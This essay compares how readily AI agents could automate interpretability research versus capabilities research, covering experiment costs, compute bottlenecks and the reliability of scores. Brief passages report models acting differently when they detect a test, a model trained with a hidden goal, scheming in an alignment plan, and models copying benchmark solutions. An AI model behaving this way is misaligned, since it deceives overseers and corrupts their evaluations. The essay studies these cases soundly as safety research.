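# Is interpretability research easier to automate than AI capabilities research?

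## What is being compared, and the objection

Interpretability research explains a trained neural network's behaviour in terms of its weights and activations. Weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed, while activations are numbers the network computes for each input. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems perform better or cost less. It covers pre-training (the long first phase, in which a language model learns to predict text), post-training (further training that turns the raw model into a useful assistant or agent), the data for both, the software around the model, and efficiency.

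AI companies want to hand a growing share of both interpretability and capabilities research to AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop, for example to write code, run experiments and read the results. Some researchers expect interpretability to be among the first fields that agents take over. They hope this will give interpretability a head start, so that developers can inspect the inside of a new class of AI systems as soon as they build them. Whether it does also depends on how much the same agents help capabilities research.

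### A typical project in each field

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a neural network has learned, because its designers specify only how it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces its modern form to the mid-2010s, when researchers inspected neurons one at a time and reported what each seemed to respond to. Much of the later work is a search for circuits, which are sets of network components that together carry out one identifiable computation.

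Suppose that a language model reads a text with the pattern A B C A B and correctly predicts C. To find the components responsible, a researcher can use activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the original text and records how strongly it favours C, then runs it on a corrupted text, say A D C A B, in which B no longer comes before C, and stores the activations. In a third run, on the original text again, the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with its stored value from the corrupted run. Barez and colleagues write the importance of a component S for an input x as

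s(x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S patched)),

where f is the model and M is a number computed from its output, such as the margin by which it prefers the right word to a wrong one. A large difference means that the prediction depends on what S contributed.

In a very small, two-layer model, researchers traced this behaviour to two kinds of attention head, the components that move information between positions in a text. A "previous-token head" copies information about each word to the next position, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. An "induction head" then uses that information to find C when B appears again. Larger models do something more complicated. To check a circuit, researchers disable it and see whether the behaviour gets worse, or leave it intact, patch everything else, and see whether the behaviour persists. Circuits seldom explain all of the behaviour.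 Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation.

A typical capabilities project tests a change to a training recipe, such as a new learning-rate schedule or a different mixture of data. The researcher trains one small model with the old recipe and one with the new, using the same amount of computation, and compares their loss, which measures how badly each predicts text it wasn't trained on. If the new recipe gives a lower loss, the researcher repeats the test with larger models, because some gains disappear with scale. The improvement can be expressed as a gain in efficiency, which is twofold if the new recipe reaches the same loss with half the computation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes efficiency gains as one measure for tracking AI progress.

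Day to day, both projects involve writing code, running a model and comparing numbers. The final number in the recipe test is more or less the result, whereas the patching project produces an explanation, with its numbers as evidence.

### Three more interpretability tools

Attention heads and neurons are awkward units of explanation, because a single one often takes part in several unrelated computations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. If h is the list of activations at one point in the model, the SAE approximates it as

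ĥ = b + Σ z_f d_f,

where b is a constant, d_f is the direction that belongs to feature f, and z_f is that feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features on any given word. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, a test of AI agents on this kind of work, use public dictionaries with 131,072 features for a single layer of Google's Gemma 2 model. Many features turn out to correspond to a recognisable concept, such as text in Portuguese, and researchers label them by looking at the passages on which they are active.

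Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. With an SAE feature, the operation is h ← h + αd_f, where h is the activation vector, d_f is the feature's direction, and α sets the strength. If the model then answers English questions in Portuguese, the researcher has causal evidence about the feature as well as a correlation. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as sentence length, from the activations of one layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it.

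### The argument for early automation

The general idea behind the argument is older than its application to interpretability. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily a solution can be verified. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by degree, not only passed or failed. He also attributes faster progress in the digital world than in the physical one to speed of iteration.

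In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, applies this kind of reasoning to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that studies internal mechanisms such as circuits. He gives three reasons for calling it a "dream problem" for research agents. Most of the experiments require only a model and some computing power. Many of the claims can be tested causally, by removing the component in question and seeing whether the finding holds. And toolkits already exist, so an agent doesn't have to build its own first. He adds that general-purpose coding agents could already look for a circuit when told to. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), which Tan co-wrote, adds that the field follows fairly standard methods, which makes a failed step easier to isolate.

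Put into premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems take over first those research fields whose experiments are digital, whose feedback is quick and whose outputs a program can score.
2. Interpretability has digital experiments, quick feedback and scorable outputs.
3. Therefore interpretability is among the first research fields that AI systems take over.

The first premise is plausible, though the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Wei notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that nearly all the popular ones are easy to verify. But he adds that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. His law is also about training a system on a task, whereas a research field includes many tasks, and a check that works well for most of them may not work for the rest.

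The second premise is stronger than what Tan claims. Being able to test a claim with an intervention doesn't mean that a program can score the research that produced it. Tan said that the bottleneck in 2025 had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they report, and his group has been building a second agent to do the reviewing. It is therefore doubtful that a program can score the research, though the other part of the premise, that the experiments are digital, is secure.

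### The objection

Grant both premises and the conclusion. A head start still does not follow, for a reason that one can also set out in steps:

1. Interpretability has a head start only if it reaches the level that a class of AI systems requires before capabilities research produces those systems.
2. Whether it does so depends on the pace of both fields and on how far each has to go.
3. The argument for early automation concerns the pace of interpretability alone.
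4. Therefore its conclusion is compatible with a head start and equally compatible with none.

A made-up case shows how both can be true. Suppose AI agents take over the two fields in the same month, before any other science, and make each ten times faster. Interpretability is then among the first fields automated, as predicted. But if, at today's pace, interpretability had six years of work left and the systems it must explain were four years away, those systems would now arrive in about five months and interpretability would finish in about seven.

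This part of the objection is a point of logic and holds whatever the facts about capabilities research are. Critics usually add an empirical claim, that capabilities research has the same three features, perhaps more strongly. Its experiments are digital too, and the loss on held-out text is about as easy to score as an output can be. If that is right, the first premise supports the opposite conclusion. In Wei's version, ease is proportional to verifiability, so AI systems should automate the more verifiable field sooner, and that would be capabilities research.

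Part of the confusion comes from people comparing interpretability with other safety research rather than with capabilities research. The post *Prospects for alignment automation* argues for automating interpretability on the grounds that its progress could be verified automatically, unlike progress in other safety research, such as the study of power-seeking. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is similarly most optimistic about safety research that experiments or formal methods can evaluate. Both comparisons may well be correct, but they don't show whether interpretability is easier to automate than capabilities research.

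Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour. They give no data, and their suggestion is about safety research as a whole. Interpretability could be an exception, because it is one of the more measurable parts of safety research. Tan and colleagues lend the suggestion some support when they remark that research on AI systems that improve AI systems has so far mostly automated training models and neglected examining what those models learned. But they were introducing a benchmark meant to fill that gap, so they had some reason to stress it, and the neglect doesn't prove that examining models is harder to automate.

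Defenders of the head start reply that capabilities research might gain less from the same agents, because large training runs consume scarce computing power. Chan and colleagues count compute bottlenecks among the things that could dampen acceleration. The reply may be right, but it concerns how much each field gains from AI systems, not which field they take over first.

### Three questions that often run together

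Which field AI systems take over first depends on automatability, meaning how readily they can do a field's work or speed it up. Automation proceeds task by task, so there is no single date when a field is taken over. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of the research institute Epoch AI and sorted their work by how easy it looked to automate. Writing prototype code (including trying out architecture changes), debugging and monitoring training runs looked easier. Choosing research directions, analysing results and deducing the causes of a system's behaviour looked harder. Agents are now well beyond the coding assistants of 2024, so the forecasts are dated, but the division of tasks is still useful. Deducing causes is one step among several for a capabilities researcher, whereas it is close to being the end product of interpretability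 research.

A field that AI systems take over later could still gain the larger speedup factor, which is the number of years of progress at today's pace that a field makes in one year with AI help. Agents could write all the code in a field and barely raise this number if the researchers there spend most of the year waiting for experiments to finish. Chan and colleagues warn that benchmark results may not translate into productivity, so they want companies to track both how well AI systems do on safety and capabilities tasks and how much faster the staff of each team say they work. They say it is unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and other teams, and they name interpretability among the areas that still lack evaluations.

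Whether either field reaches its goal in time depends on how much work remains and when it is due, as well as on speed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) uses a simple model in which AI development is a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers to study how to make Agent N+1 safe, and they finish by estimating the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (secretly working towards its own goals). The plan relies on the first agent being trustworthy and on each gap in capability being small enough that Agent N can do the research. If interpretability is to supply evidence for that estimate, it faces a new deadline with each agent. A modest speedup may be enough if little work remains, but even a large one does not help if the next agent arrives before the work is done.

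### Full reverse-engineering and narrower uses

How much work remains depends on what interpretability is for, and its practitioners disagree about that. Barez and colleagues distinguish an ambitious programme from a pragmatic one. Researchers in the ambitious programme want to reverse-engineer a model completely and develop a predictive theory of its internal algorithms. Its advocates concede that current tools fall far short. Researchers in the pragmatic programme look for whatever helps with a specific safety problem. For example, when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently after seeing signs of a test, researchers found a steering direction that suppressed its awareness of being tested, and could then observe how it behaved without that awareness. They did not need to fully explain how the awareness arises. In another study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal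 and asked teams who did not know the goal to find it.

The hidden-goal study has a ground truth, a known correct answer to check findings against, because the researchers planted the goal themselves. Nobody has such an answer for a complete account of a large model. Narrow uses therefore look easier to hand to agents, and they take less work to produce a useful result. But they complicate the comparison, because pragmatic researchers do not insist on looking inside the model. If careful prompting exposes the hidden goal just as well, the success does not count as interpretability as defined here.

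Advocates of the ambitious programme also doubt that narrow successes are enough, because they think partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failure modes or deceptive internal processes in the next generation of systems. If they are right, interpretability would still be late even if agents delivered every narrow tool on schedule.

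## The cost and speed of experiments in the two fields

Researchers in both fields run their experiments on computers, but the fields may differ in how much an experiment costs and how long it takes to produce a result. An agent will find out much sooner which ideas work if it can test a hundred a day instead of one.

### One patching experiment and one training run

As a rule of thumb, running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter (or weight) for each token (a word or part of a word). Training takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every weight.

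GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads. Suppose a researcher wants to know which heads a behaviour depends on, and has 100 pairs of original and corrupted prompts, each 15 tokens long. Every pair requires one patched run per head and two ordinary runs, which makes 146. The whole experiment takes

2 × (1.24 × 10⁸) × 15 × 146 × 100 ≈ 5 × 10¹³ operations.

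Now suppose a capabilities researcher tries out a training recipe on a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text. One run takes

6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

If a GPU, the chip most of this work runs on, does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training run takes about 83 GPU-hours, or ten hours on a machine with eight GPUs. That speed is realistic. One run in the *Leaderboard* for nanochat, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's open program for training small language models, works out to about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on each of eight Nvidia H100 chips. At $3 per GPU-hour, the price Karpathy uses in his notes to nanochat, the billion-parameter run costs about $250, and the researcher needs two, one for each recipe. The patching experiment takes about an eighth of a second on the same GPU, which is less time than it takes to load the model.

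The training run therefore takes about two million times as much computation. Some of that gap comes from the difference in model size, but training a model with 1 billion parameters would still take about 270,000 times as much computation as patching 144 heads in it. The gap also grows with model size. If developers lengthen the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, the computation for training rises with the square of that number, while the computation for one patched run rises only in proportion to it.

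Patching can take nearly as much compute as the training run above. Patching 5,000 heads of a model with 100 billion parameters, on 100 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, takes about 10²⁰ operations. But the wait is easier to shorten than in training, because patched runs do not depend on one another and the researcher can spread them over as many GPUs as are free. Training steps have to run in order, since each one starts from the weights the previous step produced.

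### Sparse autoencoders are the expensive case

Activation patching uses a model that someone else has already paid to train, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) must also be trained, with at least one per layer for a full set. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) said in *Gemma Scope* that this cost was limiting research outside industry, and they released a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models so that others would not have to train their own.

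The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Google DeepMind (2024) put their total training compute at over 20% of that used for GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, and about 15% of that used for Gemma 2 9B, one of the models under study. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so by the rule of thumb the SAEs took at least 6 × 10²² operations, equivalent to 500 of the training runs in the example.

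Training even one sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes substantial computation. An SAE with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips, or about a day for 8 billion tokens. The chips ran at roughly half their peak speed, so the job took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Karpathy's logged run used about the same number to train, from scratch, a language model as good as the original GPT-2.

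Before training any SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues had to run Gemma 2 over the text and save its activations, about 100 tebibytes for a single location in the 9B model and about 20 pebibytes overall. They calculated that storing the data for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating it. Storing it also let them retrain an SAE with new settings whenever they wanted, which makes research faster.

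The next generation was more demanding. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs and related tools on every layer of the Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind (2025) reported about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. The team also built cross-layer transcoders, which use one shared set of features to reproduce the computation of many layers, helping researchers trace circuits across them. In a naive implementation, the resources these transcoders need grow with the square of the number of layers. Specialised software made the growth roughly linear, but the team still trained the transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

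Most of these costs come before the experiments. Once a set of SAEs is public, an agent can use it for little more than the price of running the model, as the agents in Tan and colleagues' benchmark do. Probing and steering need no SAEs, and both Gemma Scope teams describe both methods as much less costly. But an agent trying to improve SAEs, or to study a model for which nobody has trained any, has computing costs much like a capabilities researcher's.

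### Capabilities experiments for less than a dollar

Many capabilities experiments cost far less than $250. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) gives an AI agent one GPU and one file of training code. The agent changes the code, trains a small language model for five minutes, checks the loss on held-out text, and keeps the change only if the loss fell. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight, at about 25 cents each. A five-minute run still takes a couple of thousand times more computation than the patching example, but this hardly matters if the agent needs minutes to think of and write the next change.

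*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), a *Fortune* report, describes a two-day session in which such an agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster. Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the older practice of having a program search through model designs and settings. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent could write arbitrary code, learn from previous experiments and use the internet. In a Hacker News exchange (achierius and karpathy, 2026), he added that a later round had produced new architecture code as well as better settings. Whether or not the criticism is fair, companies had used AutoML to automate cheap capabilities experiments for years before they had agents.

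In the NanoGPT speedruns, a public contest in the same kind of work, contestants train a model the size of GPT-2 small to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025, and later to 2 minutes 20 seconds. In a June post, Wang (2026) reported that a project at the company Recursive that uses AI to improve AI had reached 77.34 seconds. At $3 per GPU-hour, a run that short costs about 50 cents. Success in the contest therefore makes the next experiment cheaper, an advantage that explaining a circuit does not give interpretability researchers.

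Many small runs can still add up to a lot of compute. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time, and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. They did about 10,000 runs at an average of 1.4 GPU-hours each. The total was about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, as much GPU time as 170 of the billion-parameter runs.

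Work on agent software, the program around a model, requires no training, since researchers can run an existing model on test tasks with the old and new software. In both fields, then, an agent could run inexpensive experiments for a long time. Interpretability has a large cost advantage when patching is compared with pre-training, but the advantage shrinks or reverses when SAEs are compared with speedruns.

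### Whether small-model results carry over to large models

A cheap experiment on a small model is much less useful if its result holds only for that model. In capabilities research, results often carry over to larger models, at least when the difference in size is modest. Karpathy's agent found improvements on a 12-layer model, and when he tried them on a 24-layer model, the time it took to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, he explained that many earlier gains had come from the speedrun for a still smaller model.

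Settings tuned on a small model don't always suit a larger one. Karpathy had tuned the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each weight update, to half a million tokens for the 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model trained better with a million. He then wrote a rule that sets the batch size from the depth, and he now accepts only changes that work at every depth. Results also vary by chance. When he trained the same 24-layer recipe seven times, three of the models fell short of GPT-2's test score and four beat it, so anyone who ran it once could have drawn the wrong conclusion. The loss on held-out text varies less, which is one reason to use it.

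All of these models are tiny. By the figures above, Gemma 2 9B took about 10,000 times as much computation as Karpathy's GPT-2-grade model, and Gemma 2 9B is itself small. Karpathy expects leading laboratories to have swarms of agents tune small models, then try the best ideas at larger and larger scales. He concedes that this is "a lot more complex at scale", since his agent had only 630 lines of code to work on, but he calls the work "just engineering". He has long experience with such systems, and the nanochat results are consistent with his forecast, but they come from models far smaller than the ones he has in mind.

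In interpretability, methods seem to carry over to new models more easily than findings. Activation patching works on larger models too, for example, but what researchers find there is more complicated than the two-head circuit in the two-layer model. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues largely kept the earlier Gemma Scope training method, including the learning rate, but they had to train a new set of SAEs. SAEs were easier to reuse between versions of the same model. The team made those for the chat version by training the existing ones a little further, because earlier work had shown that most features survive post-training.

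In both fields, findings from small models may not carry over to large ones, but dealing with this takes different resources. A capabilities researcher doesn't need to know why a recipe works, but can be sure that it works at full scale only after a large training run. An interpretability researcher who wants to explain a large model has to examine that model, whatever the small one looked like. Because the model already exists, examining it with patching or probes takes little computation, but it may take a great deal of labour. If agents make labour cheap while chips stay scarce, interpretability benefits from this difference.

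### How scarce compute limits the gain from more labour

To put numbers on that argument, economists use a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which describes output made from inputs that can replace each other only imperfectly. For research it is

Y = [γKᵖ + (1 − γ)Lᵖ]^(1/p), with p = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here Y is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is the labour of people and AI agents. The share parameter γ is the weight of compute in today's mix of inputs. The elasticity σ measures how easily compute and labour replace each other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a lack of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input holds back output.

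Set K, L and Y to 1 today. Suppose that agents then multiply labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. With σ = 0.5, p equals −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (γ + (1 − γ)/100).

If compute's share, γ, is 0.5, the added labour doubles output, and if γ is 0.1, output rises about ninefold. Further labour would add almost nothing, because output can never exceed 1/γ times its original level, which is twice that level when γ is 0.5 and ten times when it is 0.1. This is the strongest version of the defenders' reply that capabilities research would gain less from the same agents. If compute had a share of 0.5 in capabilities research and 0.1 in interpretability, interpretability would speed up more than four times as much. Both shares are invented for the example, and the cost of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gives reason to doubt that one low figure fits all of interpretability.

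The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour matters at least as much as the share. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee, so they inferred the elasticity from the size of this response. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour substitutes.

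In a second approach, they treated the useful input as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments. The table shows what 100 times the labour would yield at these and other elasticities.

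| Elasticity σ | Output if γ = 0.5 | Output if γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 10 | 63 |
| 2.58 | 35 | 85 |

Neither estimate is very reliable. They come from 27 observations, each of one company in one year, and rely on a guess about how much compute the companies used for research. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute, and applied that ratio to every company and year. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

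The two estimates reflect a disagreement that is largely about whether results from small models carry over to large ones. People who think labour can replace compute argue that more researchers would choose their experiments better and learn more from small ones. Sceptics answer that every idea eventually needs a test at large scale. If a test with a thousandth of the compute of a full-scale run is reliable, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute for one such run. Whitfill and Wu treat that ratio as fixed, in which case it doesn't alter the elasticity. But if agents became better than people at predicting large runs from small ones, capabilities research could speed up without new chips. Karpathy's results are weak evidence that this could happen.

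Other work does not settle how easily labour can substitute for compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the special case σ = 1 and gives labour a weight of 0.7, because wages make up about 70% of spending on research and development. A hundredfold increase in labour would then raise research effort about 25 times. But that share describes research in general, and AI research probably depends more on compute than most. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61, but this measures substitution between research tasks, not between compute and labour. He says his model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments.

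His model also shows how progress can still stall in a field where experiments cost almost nothing. If AI systems can do a share α of the tasks in a field and people must do the rest, then even unlimited AI labour multiplies research effort by at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)). With his value for the elasticity σ, the limit is about 6 times if AI systems can do half the tasks and about 370 times if they can do nine tenths. If agents could run every patching experiment but people still had to judge whether the explanations were right, a shortage of people rather than compute would limit interpretability research.

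Agents also need compute to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for running AI systems, for experiments and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. The researchers whom Owen interviewed also said that agents' compute needs might slow automation, particularly if the agents run their own experiments. An agent that spends an hour planning a patching experiment and a fraction of a second running it uses most of its compute on planning. Even in the parts of interpretability where experiments need the least compute, more agents would require more chips, which laboratories would have to take from other uses.

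## What can be scored in the two fields

An agent that runs a hundred small experiments overnight also has to decide which results to keep. If it needs a person for that, the work can go only as fast as the person reviews the results. Both fields have scores that a program can compute without human judgment. The table lists the main ones and what researchers hope to learn from each.

| Field | Score | What a program computes | What researchers want to know |
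|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Held-out loss | Average of −log p on text outside the training data, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token | Whether the recipe produces a better model |
| Capabilities | Benchmark accuracy | Share of test problems the model solves | Whether the model can do that kind of work |
| Capabilities | Time to a target loss | Training time until the loss reaches a fixed value | Whether the recipe is more efficient |
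| Capabilities | Cost per token | Price of the computation for one token of output | Whether the model is cheap to run |
| Interpretability | Reconstruction error | ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the activations h and the SAE's approximation ĥ | Whether the SAE has found the features the model uses |
| Interpretability | Sparsity (L0) | Average number of SAE features active on a token | The same |
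| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | Share of passages on which a feature's description correctly predicts whether the feature is active | Whether the description is true |
| Interpretability | Circuit faithfulness | Share of the model's performance that survives when every component outside the circuit is patched | Whether the circuit is the mechanism |
| Interpretability | Steering effect | Change in the output after adding a feature's direction to the activations | Whether the feature causes the behaviour |

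Researchers often convert reconstruction error into explained variance, 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖², where E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. It equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always returning the mean. In automated interpretability, a language model reads passages on which a feature is active, writes a description of the feature, and uses it to make predictions about M further passages. The score is the share of predictions ŷ that match the truth y, written (1/M) Σ 1[ŷ_m = y_m] in the notation of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025).

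A steering score should also measure side effects. One of the eight SAE tests in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) does this. It alters the SAE features active on the word "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan, then checks that the model still gives French as the local language. The score is the average of the two results.

The fields differ in how closely these scores match what researchers want. Time to a target loss and cost per token measure it almost directly, because cheaper training and cheaper use are among the goals of capabilities research. Held-out loss and benchmark accuracy are proxy metrics, meaning they stand in for the real goal, since a company wants a useful model rather than a good predictor of web pages. In interpretability, a researcher who wants to know whether an SAE has found the model's own features can compute only how accurately and how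 sparsely it rebuilds the activations. To infer from these scores that the SAE has found the model's own features, the researcher has to assume that no other set of features could rebuild the activations as well with so few active at once.

### How an SAE can score better and explain less

That assumption can fail in a simple case. Suppose a model represents the word "pig" as the sum of two features, h = m + p, where m stands for "mammal" and p for "pig". An SAE that matches the model has a feature for each, and both are active on the word. During training, the direction of the SAE's pig feature may change to m + p, while its mammal feature stops activating on pigs. The reconstruction is just as good but uses one active feature instead of two, so the SAE's score improves. A researcher who uses the mammal feature to find every passage about mammals will miss the ones about pigs.

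Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault called feature absorption, giving the example of a feature for words that start with S that might be active on 95% of such words and fail on an arbitrary 5%. Automated interpretability would barely detect the fault, because the description "starts with S" still predicts the feature's activity correctly for nearly every passage.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that an infinitely wide SAE with only one active feature at a time could have a separate feature for every possible activation. It would get the best possible scores for reconstruction and sparsity but explain nothing, because it would only be a list of activations.

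In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of SAE on artificial data whose true features were known. They generated 3,200 random features in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAEs reached an explained variance of about 71%. But one recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. An agent choosing between the four by explained variance would have had no reason to prefer the one that recovered the most features.

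Real models have no such answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had some of their parameters fixed at or near random values. The constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for automated interpretability against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on the kind of editing test that changes Paris's country to Japan. These results are slightly less damning than they seem, because the SAEs under the mildest constraint could still learn a good deal. Their feature directions could move until cosine similarity with their random starting points fell to 0.8, which allows a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, compared with about 0.02 by chance. But SAEs whose directions could not move at all also stayed competitive, which is harder to explain this way.

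Scores on a definite task can be more informative than reconstruction scores. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), a random-weight baseline's reconstruction scores fell in a similar range to those of SAEs for two trained image models. The baseline was much worse at identifying anatomy, scoring 0.61–0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the best SAEs scored about 0.82 and 0.85. But such a test requires labelled examples. People can label only concepts they have already thought of, and one reason to look inside a model is to find concepts they haven't.

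Reconstruction error is precise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the other tests in SAEBench, which he helped write. On some settings, two of them gave worse scores the longer an SAE trained. He also trained four similar variants of an SAE three times each. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

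An agent tuning SAEs therefore has one stable score, which can't show whether the features are real, and several scores that bear more directly on that question but are mostly too noisy to guide small changes. More data may reduce the noise. The most reliable test in Chanin's audit, which checks whether a few features can pick out a known concept, uses 113 datasets, compared with five in an older version. However, more data would not remove the assumption that links the test's score to the model's own features.

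### Errors in coding benchmarks

Capabilities scores have faults too. The best-documented ones are in SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which an AI system has to fix a problem in real software and hidden automated tests check the fix. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers check 1,699 of the original tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the cause was the models or the tasks.

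OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one task's tests rejected any solution without a function named "get_annotation". In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what was described. In one such task, the description mentioned one bug and the tests checked for three.

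The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, or about 82 tasks. If none of them can be solved fairly, no model could fairly score much above 84%. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also had an unfair advantage, because each could reproduce details of certain tasks or their solutions from training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation. Frontier models had gone from solving 23.3% of its 731 public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review relying mainly on AI agents found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. Even by the lower count, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 72.6%, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. One possible explanation is that some tests accept incomplete fixes. Another is that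 models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models did this. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone who had audited the whole set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, a lower share than OpenAI had found broken.

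These are serious errors in leading benchmarks, but people can recognise them. An engineer can read a rejected fix, run the program and see that it works. Five engineers reviewed each SWE-bench Pro task that OpenAI's first filter had flagged, and "not broken" was not their most common verdict on any of them. Nobody can inspect an SAE feature in the same way and confirm that the model uses it. A capabilities researcher testing a training recipe can also use held-out loss instead of coding benchmarks. Held-out loss has no hidden tests to get wrong, although it is also vulnerable to test text leaking into the training data.

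### Comparing an agent's explanations with published ones

Programs can already find circuits and compute how faithful they are, but a faithful circuit is only a list of components, and somebody still has to explain what each one does. Researchers can score an agent's explanations by giving it a circuit that experts have already explained and checking whether it reaches the same conclusions.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) does this with six published analyses. One of the best known concerns how GPT-2 small completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components and 20 example prompts. In each round it proposed three to five hypotheses about a component, designed experiments such as activation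 patching, and read the results. It made 6,382 tool calls in all, about 14 per component. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's explanations to one in the original publication.

For comparison, Haklay and colleagues gave Claude a fixed batch of experimental results and had it explain each component in one attempt. This baseline did about as well as the agent. Both often agreed with the experts, but not consistently.

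The result could mean that the agent gained little from designing its own experiments, or that the comparison was too crude to detect a gain. The comparison is based only on the final explanation, so an agent that tested its ideas carefully gets no more credit than a model that guessed well.

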